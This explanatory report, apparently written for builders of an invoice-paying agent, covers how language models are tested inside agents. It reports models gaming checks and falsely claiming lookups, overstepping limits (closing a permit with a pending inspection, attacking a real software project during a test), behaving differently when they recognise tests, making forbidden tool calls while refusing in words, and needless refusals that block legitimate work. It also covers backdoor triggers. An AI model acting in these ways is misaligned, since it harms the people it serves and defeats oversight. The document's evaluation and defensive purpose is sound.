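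The test should also include harmless requests that look suspicious, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. The security firm's invoice for "exploit development" is a good example.

### Cheating and false reports of success

Developers train many models by rewarding them when their work passes an automatic check. A model can learn to pass checks without doing the work, for example by finding a hidden answer key. Researchers call this reward hacking. They measure it by giving an agent tasks that contain a shortcut and counting the runs in which the agent takes it.

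TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's results for 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by three other OpenAI models and then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. A different Google model did best on hostile text, so an integrator can't choose a planner by the provider's general reputation.

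Gray Swan developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes some of the ranked models. Gray Swan says it pays for its own public evaluations and controls the findings. Nvidia's models did poorly on both hostile text and cheating, which makes favouritism unlikely.

Cheating rates are quite different on another benchmark, CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety released in October 2026. Opus 5.5 had a cheating rate of 11%, according to IT Brew. No other model scored below 39%, and Grok reached 78%. Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Grok on both benchmarks, but the rates depend on how tempting the scenarios are, what counts as cheating, and what instructions the model gets. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes limit cheating.

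In the invoice agent, the planner might report that it checked the supplier's account when it never ran the lookup. Gray Swan advises aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each of 50,000 invoices a year gave the planner one opportunity, and it cheated at the lowest measured rate of 0.8%, it would skip about 400 checks a year. The true figure is probably lower, since ordinary invoices are less likely to lead to cheating than the test scenarios are.

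False reports are easier to catch than most failures because the scaffold keeps its own record of tool calls. A few lines of code can block any payment that isn't preceded by a lookup. That check doesn't prove that the planner used the result, so the test set should include cases in which the lookup returns a different account.

### Knowing when to stop or ask

In the running example, the invoice agent goes wrong because the planner carries on when it should pass the matter to a person. Tests for this failure give an agent a task that it cannot safely finish with the information or authority it has. In the joint exercise, some tasks told the agent to send something to a person whose name matched several contacts, and the safe response was to ask which one. A planner that finds two suppliers with similar names faces the same choice between asking and guessing.

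*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in 1,072 simulated workplace scenarios. A second model played a user who, for up to four turns, kept pressing the agent to proceed. One scenario closely resembles invoice approval. The agent has to update a building permit. According to a summary, the building has passed all its inspections, but the original records show that a fire inspection is pending. The agent may investigate and make recommendations but must not close the permit. In the published example, it looks up the records, sees the pending inspection and closes the permit anyway two turns later.

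On average, judges rated 47.1% of the runs unsafe. Each model did every scenario twice, once with instructions saying it was trusted to work independently and once with a warning not to exceed its permissions. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour for most types of risk, and an integrator can add it to the prompt in a sentence or two.

The average isn't a reliable forecast for a current model. The 12 models included some from 2024, and the simulated user applied pressure in every run, which suppliers and colleagues do not always do. GPT-5.4 was one of the models tested, but it also expanded the scenarios, played the user and served as the main judge, so its blind spots could affect the result at each of those steps. Jia and colleagues used three other judge models and human reviewers to check its verdicts.

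The integrator should also count unnecessary questions, because an agent that asked about every invoice would get a perfect safety score without saving anyone any work. If people have to answer questions about half the invoices, they may start approving them without looking.

### Tampering, data handling and licences

Someone could alter a model's weights before the integrator downloads them, or plant examples in its training data. Either could produce a model that behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase. An ordinary test almost certainly won't include that phrase, so even an excellent score is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with the model.

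For open weights, the integrator can compare the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the provider published. A match rules out changes made after publication but doesn't verify the training data. If a hosting company runs the model, the integrator also needs the identity checks described earlier. For closed models, the integrator has to rely on the provider's account of how it protects its weights and selects its data. In the invoice agent, the best defence may be to limit the damage. A reader with a hidden trigger could only return a false record, which the scaffold can compare with the supplier file.

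Data handling is mostly a matter of contracts, because the integrator cannot confirm from outside most of what providers and hosts say about it. Invoices contain bank details and sometimes the names and addresses of private individuals, so the integrator has to find out what each provider and host stores, for how long, in which country, and whether anyone may read it or train on it. It has to ask the same questions about the fallback and any filters, which receive the same invoices.

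The integrator can test how the model itself handles private information. One task in the joint exercise asked the agent to publish messages from a file, one of which contained a password. The safe response was to leave it out or ask. The two models together passed only about 35% of the tasks on leaking sensitive information. Seah and colleagues deliberately used a simple agent with few safeguards, so a well-built agent should do better. The integrator could test the invoice agent's planner with an email in which one supplier asks about another supplier's payments.

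Licences matter most for open-weight models. Even when the weights are public, a licence may restrict commercial use, use in certain industries or use by large companies. Closed providers' terms of use may forbid some automated decisions or require human oversight. The agent in the example pays without human approval, so its builder should read the licence or terms of use for all four models before testing.

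### Errors by automated judges

Testers cannot read thousands of agent runs, so they usually have another model grade them. The joint exercise tested how well this works. Its designers wrote 156 tasks about fraud and leaks of sensitive information, adapting most of them from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Two models performed the tasks as agents, with simulated tools. Two others, a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one, judged the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. People who knew the language judged the same runs, with the models' verdicts kept on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human judges.

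Seah and colleagues then counted the runs on which a judge model and the human annotator disagreed about pass or fail, leaving out runs that the annotator could not assess. Depending on the language, the large judge disagreed with the annotator on 15% to 36% of runs and the smaller judge on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Some of the judges' errors were basic. One task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In another, a judge noted that the agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an outright refusal. Other disagreements were less clear-cut. When an agent began a harmful task and paused to ask a question, people marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but some judges passed it because the agent had not finished. The judges were usually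 more lenient than people, although both groups were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

Human annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other about the same run, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Part of the 15% to 41% therefore reflects unclear tasks.

Judges can do much better with narrower questions. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how robots behave around people, breaks each verdict into specific items. Its judge agreed with the majority of three people on about 90% of sampled items, about as often as the people agreed with each other. Newer judge models may also have helped. By contrast, agreement between two judge models is weak evidence that either is accurate. *JFinBench* reports a correlation of 0.94 between two judges' scores, but both could be making the same mistakes.

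The effect on a measured failure rate depends on how common failures are. If a share *p* of runs really fail, and the judge misses a share *m* of failures and wrongly fails a share *f* of good runs, the measured rate is:

measured rate = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

Suppose half of all runs fail, and the judge misses 30% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of good runs. The measured failure rate is 37.5%, so the model looks better than it is. Now suppose only one run in 10,000 fails, and the judge wrongly fails 1% of good runs. The measured failure rate is about 1%, a hundred times too high, and nearly every reported failure is a false alarm.

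An integrator with a target of one wrong payment in 10,000 should use code instead of a judge model wherever code is enough, for example to compare the account that received the money with the known correct one. Judge models are useful for questions without a simple answer, such as whether the planner clearly described what was uncertain about an invoice it referred to a person. Someone should check a sample of those verdicts, including the passes, because most of a lenient judge's mistakes are wrong passes.

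These findings are also relevant to the reviewer, which judges payments as a judge model grades test runs. If the integrator asks it only whether a payment looks acceptable, it may be as lenient as the judges in the exercise. It will probably do better with specific questions, such as whether the supplier's bank account has changed and whether anyone has confirmed the change.

### Models that recognise tests

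If a model recognises that it is being tested, its behaviour may not show how it will act in real use. In at least seven of the joint exercise's runs in English, an agent seemed aware that its environment was simulated. In one of them, the agent completed a harmful task and added a warning to use such simulations responsibly.

Believing that nobody real is involved can make a model behave worse. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious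 case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and it had described the people it was deceiving as simulated.

The institute published its investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in October. The researchers replayed the episode with simulated tools and changed the summary that the model used to keep track of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when they let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When they explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

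Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they stated that an attack would harm real people. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that, in a separate replay by Anthropic, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time and three other models between 0% and 13%.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave better. Of the seven models, only Opus 5.5 did not attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that someone might be testing its conduct. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. A good score from a newer model may therefore reflect better behaviour, better detection of tests or both.

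Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model said the situation was simulated. The incident strongly supports this, because Mythos 5 gave the same excuse when its targets were real. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, but it counts for more if the model had no sign that it was in a test. Such tests seem possible, since *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports test runs that none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from real use.

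An integrator has an advantage in making tests realistic because it replays real stored invoices. The disconnected payment tool should return an ordinary confirmation, and any made-up invoices should have believable company names and amounts. If a provider shows the model's reasoning, the integrator can search it for remarks about being tested. The integrator should give the planner a suspicious invoice, not just ask what it would do with one.

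### Checks for the invoice agent

The table applies these checks to three of the four models. The fallback needs the same checks as the planner.

| Check | Reader | Planner | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and tool calls | High priority: exact account numbers | High: right supplier, right values in each tool call | High: share of wrong payments blocked and of correct ones delayed |
| Consistency | High: repeated readings of the same scans | High: repeated decisions on the same and slightly altered invoices | High: repeated verdicts on the same wrong payments |
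| Hostile text | High: sees every invoice first | High: receives text from records and tools | Medium: high if it also sees the invoice |
| Refusal | Low: should read all genuine invoices | Medium: dishonest requests from staff, harmless invoices that look suspicious | Low: should give a verdict on every payment |
| Cheating and false reports | Medium: invented values for unreadable fields | High: claims of lookups that never ran | High: approvals without a real comparison |
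| Stopping or asking | Medium: should mark unreadable fields as unknown | High: should pass mismatched accounts to a person | High: should block a payment if information is missing |
| Tampering | Medium: fingerprint of the weights, identity of the hosted model | Medium: provider A's account of its security | Medium: provider C's account of its security |
| Data and licence terms | High: licence for the weights, storage by the hosting company | High: storage by provider A, terms on automated payments | High: storage by provider C, terms on automated payments |

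## Whether a model can be called safe apart from its use

Each of these checks concerns one property of a model in one role. Providers and regulators often want a broader judgment that a model is safe, and integrators would save a lot of work if they could buy a safe model and build on it. Critics in computer science and safety engineering argue that this judgment has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the model will be used.

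### The argument from missing context

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter. Their argument mainly concerns misuse, and goes as follows:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on its context, meaning who uses it and what for.
2. The model cannot see that context, because anyone who wants to misuse it can leave the revealing details out of the request.
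3. Without those details, the model cannot decide correctly which requests to refuse. Safety therefore cannot reside in the model alone, and most defences against misuse have to be outside it.

Few people dispute that harm depends on context. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) records that participants in the US workshop agreed on this, and gives the example of a robot that spills water. The spill does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

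Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of missing context is phishing. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. A model can therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses work better, no matter who wrote the email.

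Missing context also leads models to refuse legitimate work. According to *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, guardrails kept closed models from helping defenders during a cyberattack in July 2026, and an open-weight model helped instead.

Providers can supply some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying who users are, for example by checking their institution, and using the result to decide which answers they may receive. Anthropic already vets the partners who can use Mythos 5. But the provider does the vetting, not the model, so such vetting supports Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion even though it weakens one of their premises.

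Narayanan and Kapoor also allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them. They had listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it because a model cannot know whether the person shown consented. They still think it worthwhile for a model to refuse all requests for nude images. This concession is important because it means a model does not need to judge the context when refusing every request of a certain kind would do little harm.

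### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI who previously worked at OpenAI, replied in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

O'Keefe can accept that harm depends on context and that models often lack that context. He rejects the unstated premise that a measure has to sort requests correctly to be worth having. The two sides also mean different things by "model property". Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone can judge safety from the model alone, while O'Keefe asks whether changing the model is sometimes the best way to reduce harm. Both can be right, just as better brakes save lives even though nobody can tell from the brakes alone how many people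 a car will kill.

How much each side gets right depends on the example. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds fully for a model that writes polite emails. If someone asks the invoice agent's planner to tell a customer about new bank details, the email would read the same whether the change was real or part of a fraud.

A model that could help someone make weapons is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information about pathogens is already online, that the difficult steps are in the laboratory, and that most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary biology. To be certain that a model could not help, its developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering questions. But the developer can reduce the risk by making it refuse only the most dangerous questions, which very few people have a legitimate reason to ask.

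The risk also looks greater than it did in 2024. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers of the most capable closed models now rate them "High" risk for cyber and biological misuse and have added safeguards. Open-weight models are close behind and lack effective safeguards. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the provider's filters, which leaves only measures built into the model, such as removing dangerous material from its training data. Those measures can fail too. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) recommends combining controls on training data, on the weights and on the surrounding system because each has weaknesses when used alone, which supports O'Keefe's view.

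A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as one that someone might plant in the reader. The fault is in the weights, so every system that uses them has it. The user is not misusing anything, and information about the user would not help. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies less strongly outside misuse, so this case does not refute them, but it shows that their title is too broad. Even here, the harm depends on the use, because a check against the supplier file would catch a false account number.

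### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers object to calling a model safe partly because of how they define safety. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby explain that safety engineers use the word for the harm a system may do to its environment, while AI researchers use it for a wide range of harms. By the engineers' definition, a model without an environment is neither safe nor unsafe. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron, and that many safety-critical applications should use simpler systems.

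*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two ways of assessing safety. Upstream safety concerns a model's capabilities, such as whether it could help someone build a bioweapon or evade human control. The evidence comes mostly from benchmarks and experts who try to make the model misbehave. Downstream safety starts with a hazard in a particular setting, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and traces the failures that could cause it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because frail people may move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important precaution may be to switch off the same robot's autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

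Results from testing a foundation model are hard to use in a safety analysis of a product built on it. Safety engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations, while attackers have got past models' safeguards in tens of percent of attempts. McDermid and colleagues point out that even this large gap does not show that a product is unsafe, because its safety depends on how it is used.

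McDermid and colleagues suggest using upstream findings to prompt downstream questions. Researchers know, for instance, that models can fail when their inputs differ from their training data. An engineer working on a self-driving car would then ask whether the differences between French and German road signs could lead the car onto an unsafe path. McDermid and colleagues leave a systematic method for this to future research.

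### Safety elements out of context

Car makers use many parts whose suppliers do not know which vehicle they will end up in. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, therefore includes the "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier develops for an assumed use. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, explains how this works for software:

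1. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and shows that the part meets them, with a degree of rigour that depends on the danger.
2. The supplier writes a safety manual that lists these requirements and the conditions under which the part meets them, called assumptions of use.
3. The integrator works out what its own vehicle requires and checks that the supplier's assumed requirements match.
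4. The integrator confirms that all the assumptions of use hold. If they do not, it has to add safety measures or choose another part.

The supplier's safety claims for the part hold only when the vehicle meets the manual's assumptions of use.

McDermid and colleagues consider this difficult in practice, and give the example of a flat electric motor on which one of them advised. A car maker could install one on each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one on each front wheel. It could also drive only the rear wheels, with one motor on the axle or one on each wheel. The layout affects what happens when a motor fails, since a faulty motor on a single wheel could pull the car to one side. Analysing all these layouts was more complex than analysing one actual design. Even so, Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* reports that most suppliers now seem to understand what the standard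 requires and have organised their production around it, though many criticised it at first.

The motor had four arrangements, but nobody could list all the ways to use a general-purpose model. The EU's AI Act requires something similar to a list in Annex XII, published by the European Commission, which says a provider has to tell companies that build on its model which tasks it is intended for and which types of system it can go into. "Drafting text and using business software" might meet that requirement, but it would give those companies nothing to test. A useful entry has to define what counts as failure, but *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) notes that there is no settled standard of correctness for open-ended outputs.

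A general-purpose model also does far more than any integrator needs. ISO 26262 accepts unneeded functions in a part if the integrator can make sure they stay inactive, and ZVEI suggests checking that the application calls only the functions it needs. The invoice agent's builder cannot switch off the reader's ability to follow instructions hidden in a document. The builder can only limit the consequences, by giving the reader no tools and accepting only a record with fixed fields from it.

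Listing the assumed uses of the whole model therefore seems hopeless, but listing them for one role is feasible. The entry for the invoice reader could specify printed invoices in four languages, a minimum scan quality, a particular prompt and a fixed copy of the weights. It could require that the model get the account number wrong on fewer than one invoice in 1,000. Providers could publish and test such entries for common uses, but until they do, integrators have to write their own.

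### Language models under car-safety standards

Car makers also have a specification for AI, ISO/PAS 8800. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), it covers AI models and the AI system that contains them, while ISO 26262 still covers conventional components and the complete vehicle function. ISO 21448 covers functions that can be dangerous even when nothing is broken.

In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) used ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 to examine language models that turn a driver's spoken commands into actions. They tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program in which a speech model transcribes the command and a language model chooses a script to control the vehicle. For each of four language models, they spoke 30 commands into a laptop, ten each about highways, intersections and parking.

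| Language model | Average response time | Longest response time | Agreement with simple keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | More than 17.5 s | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 86 metres in 3.1 seconds. The last column does not measure accuracy, because the keyword rules are sometimes wrong. For "Please speed up", the rules selected a lane change to the left, and so did all four models.

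GPT-3.5 Turbo refused the command "Stop here please", saying that it could not assist. An unnecessary refusal that would only annoy a chatbot user could kill someone in a car. When the driver asked to slow down and move right, the speech model returned an empty transcript, and Claude Opus 4.5 still chose to change lanes to the left. A test that gave the language model the correct text would have missed this error.

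Feakins and colleagues could not complete a safety case for either response time or value alignment (whether the AI's behaviour matches human values and intentions). ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on alignment. Its suggestions include adversarial tests, written instructions about values and training on human feedback. The buyer of a closed model can test it and write instructions, but generally has to leave the training to the provider.

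The experiment used only 30 commands per model, which is enough to show that these failures can happen but too few to estimate how often. Response times also depend on the host and the network. Feakins and colleagues conclude that models that reason at length before answering are entirely unsuitable for cars. This conclusion is too strong, because their evidence comes from two Gemini models, one of which was so slow that they abandoned its test.

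### Putting confidence in simpler parts

Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that tests alone cannot justify very high confidence in any system. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A billion hours of testing would take about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

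Aircraft makers need much less testing because they understand their designs. If careful analysis makes engineers 95% confident that a system has no faults, then *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours. So they need only 10,000 hours of tests to be confident about the first 100,000 hours of use. Experience from each year then supports a prediction for the next.

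One way to assure a system that contains AI is to seek confidence in the AI itself through training, testing and internal safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective. Because nobody understands the workings of a large neural network well enough to justify that confidence, they prefer what they call the dependability perspective, which is to rely on guards, simpler parts that check the AI's actions while the system runs. For example, ordinary navigation software can detect that an AI-controlled drone is about to leave its permitted airspace and steer it back.

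The invoice agent has a much easier target than an aircraft, and testing is feasible because 30,000 invoices without a wrong payment would be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby warn, though, that even a target of one failure in 1,000 requires test cases that accurately represent real use and a reliable way to recognise failures. A guard would still help. If the scaffold allowed payments only to accounts already in the supplier file, and only people could change that file, the agent could not have sent $4,180 to the fraudster's new account, however badly its models performed.

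The best reply to Bloomfield and Rushby, which they acknowledge, is that a guard often needs AI to detect what is happening. Conventional software can calculate a car's braking distance, but it needs AI to recognise a pedestrian. Similarly, the invoice agent's guard can check that an account belongs to a particular supplier, but the models identify which supplier sent the invoice. If they pick another supplier with a similar name, the guard will approve the payment. Some confidence therefore has to rest on the models, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such systems need both perspectives.

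Understanding how a model was trained might also partly replace understanding its weights. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, training a model that learns only to make honest predictions is unlikely to produce unintended goals that raise the odds of harm above a set limit. The training must not reward the model for the effects its predictions have on the world, and the scaffold must make its choices by explicit, audited criteria.

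The guarantee covers only one model at a time, and it does not ensure that the training data contain enough information to recognise every hazard. It also does not apply to the models in today's agents, which learn partly from the results of their actions. The argument makes a guarantee about a model seem possible in principle, but even this guarantee depends on the scaffold.

### What can be stated about a model

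A simple formula separates what belongs to the model from what belongs to its use. Let D(x) be the share of an agent's inputs that are *x*, and P(y | x) the probability that the model answers *y*. Let H(x, y) be the average harm that this answer does in this agent. Then:

expected harm per input = Σ_x D(x) · Σ_y P(y | x) · H(x, y)

Tests of a model provide evidence about P for the inputs and settings the tester chose. D and H depend on how the model is used. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model often lacks the information to determine H. O'Keefe is right that if an answer does great harm in nearly every setting, making the model less likely to give it will help nearly everywhere.

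A model can be said to have a property if that property depends only on P and a specified set of inputs. For example, the property could be that the reader, with particular weights, precision and prompt, returns a wrong account number for one in 1,000 scans of a certain kind. It could also be that a planted instruction succeeds at a certain rate within 15 attempts, or that a certain phrase triggers a backdoor.

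Being safe, being safe for paying invoices, and the rate of wrong payments all depend on H, so they cannot be stated about a model alone. If an agent pays whatever account the reader returns, an error rate of one in 1,000 is ten times the allowance. If the agent pays only accounts in the supplier file, most of the same errors only cause delays. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) notes that most safety evaluations test models without considering who will use them or how. The results of those evaluations are therefore evidence about P.

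The conditions also have to specify what "the model" includes. Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its AI was incapable of scheming against its developers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its scaffold, memory, tools and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

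A model can behave better than its predecessors and still be more dangerous. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, and probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, whom climbers hire for more dangerous routes.

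## Whether test results hold once the model is inside an agent

A test shows how a model answers the inputs that the tester chose. Inside an agent, the scaffold writes most of the input. It can add instructions, leave out information, or ask for a tool call where the test asked for a sentence. An integrator that relies on test results therefore makes an inference:

1. The model showed a property under test, such as refusing fraudulent requests.
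2. The agent resembles the test in the respects that matter for that property.
3. So the model will show the property inside the agent.

It is hard to establish that a test resembles the agent in the ways that matter, because nobody knows in advance what those are. Three experiments help by changing something specific between the test and the agent. One ran the same questions through different scaffolds, one gave models tools as well as text, and one compared models' answers about a risk with their actions when a task involved it.

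### The same questions through different scaffolds

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put up to 2,617 test questions to six models, first directly and then through three scaffolds. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and refusal, including whether models answer harmless requests that look suspicious. Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting data and scored 60,112 answers.

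The scaffolds work as follows:

- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds.
- **Critic:** a second call to the same model criticises the first answer, which the model may then revise once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into smaller ones, separate calls answer them, and a last call combines the answers.

The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both drops were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance. With map-reduce, the rate fell by 7.3 points to 68.6%, which is about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The table gives the change for each model in percentage points, and negative numbers mean worse behaviour.

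| Model | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | No data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |

Map-reduce did badly largely because it lost information. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, but the calls that answered the smaller questions rarely saw the choices. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold and found that half originally included answer options, but only 8 of the 423 inputs to these calls did. The last call saw the original question again, but had to pick an option using answers that were usually written without seeing the options. On the benchmark of common misconceptions, correct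 answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%.

Gringras then restored the options in the middle calls and tested five models on 200 questions. Four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Missing options therefore explain much of the loss, though the repaired prompts also told the models to consider the options, and that instruction may itself have helped.

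The invoice agent loses information in the same way when the reader's record leaves out the note about a change of bank. A planner might treat such a note as a warning every time it is tested on complete invoices, but inside the agent it would never receive the note.

### How the format of a question changes the score

Scores also depend on whether a question is multiple-choice. Gringras wrote 220 questions, each with and without answer choices, and gave both versions to five models.

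| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

A list of options may lead a model to pick the answer the user wants to hear, which it might not have produced otherwise. On general knowledge questions, the list probably helps, because recognising a right answer is easier than recalling it. Some of the difference may also come from the grading, since code marked the multiple-choice answers and a judge model marked the others. Gringras therefore treats these gaps as differences in measurement, not as proof that the models became safer or more dangerous.

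The gaps still matter to someone choosing a model, because the best model can change with the question format. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple choice, with 57% against 42% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was best in the open-ended format, with 75% against 60% for GPT-5.2. The invoice agent's planner uses neither format, because it has to return a tool call.

### Opposite changes behind one average

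Map-reduce barely affected sycophancy on average across five models, with a gain of 0.4 points. But the rate at which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. These changes differ by 35.6 points, although both models answered the same questions in the same scaffold.

The questions describe a user and the user's views, and Gringras found that models sometimes copied those views into the smaller questions. Opus 4.6 copied them in about 50% of cases and Llama 4 in 26%. Llama 4 resisted the views 36% of the time when it left them out and 12% of the time when it copied them. This may explain the opposite movements, but Gringras looked for the pattern after seeing the results, and the questions where models tend to copy the views may also be harder in other ways.

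One model's average score can mislead too. Llama 4's overall score rose slightly under map-reduce, while its refusals of unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. The critic looked harmless on average, but it reduced accuracy from 85% to 68% on bias questions whose answer was in the text. In a follow-up experiment, strong instructions to look for bias made models answer "unknown" to 32% of such questions, up from 9%. A payment reviewer told to suspect fraud everywhere might block correct payments for the same reason.

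The good result for ReAct is weaker evidence than it looks, because its only tools were a calculator, a notepad and a search of the question itself, and the models used them in about a quarter of runs. Real agents read outside documents and change records. Gringras also built much of the test software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, but map-reduce still showed a drop of 5.6 points when that model was excluded.

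### Refusing in words while making the call

In Gringras's experiment the model still answered in text. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave models tools and compared what they wrote with what they did. The models acted as simulated agents in six fields, including finance, medicine and law. Each agent received requests for data or actions that its role did not allow, and many of these requests used tricks such as an invented emergency or a false claim of authority. Code checked every tool call against a list of forbidden ones. The experiment also included some legitimate requests as a control, and produced 17,420 usable runs in total.

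Every request came with one of three system prompts. One was neutral, one added three sentences about checking authorisation and protecting personal data, and one added three sentences encouraging the agent to use its tools. The table shows how often each model made no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Encouraged to use tools | Neutral, only runs with a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
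| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 14% |

A refusal in text did not reliably mean that the model had avoided forbidden tool calls. When GPT-5.2 was encouraged to use tools, it refused in its final message in 266 runs, but in 211 of those (79%) it had also made a forbidden call. For Claude the figure was 7%. Safety instructions lowered the range to between 1% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek, but all six models still sometimes made forbidden calls in runs where they refused.

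This result is hard to interpret because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the message that came after the tool calls. A model could have fetched private data, detected the problem and declined to reveal it. Refusing at that point would be a partial success after a database query, but too late after a bank transfer. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) removes some of the doubt. In its tests of open-weight models, 34% of harmful calls came with a written refusal in the same turn, before the model could have received any result.

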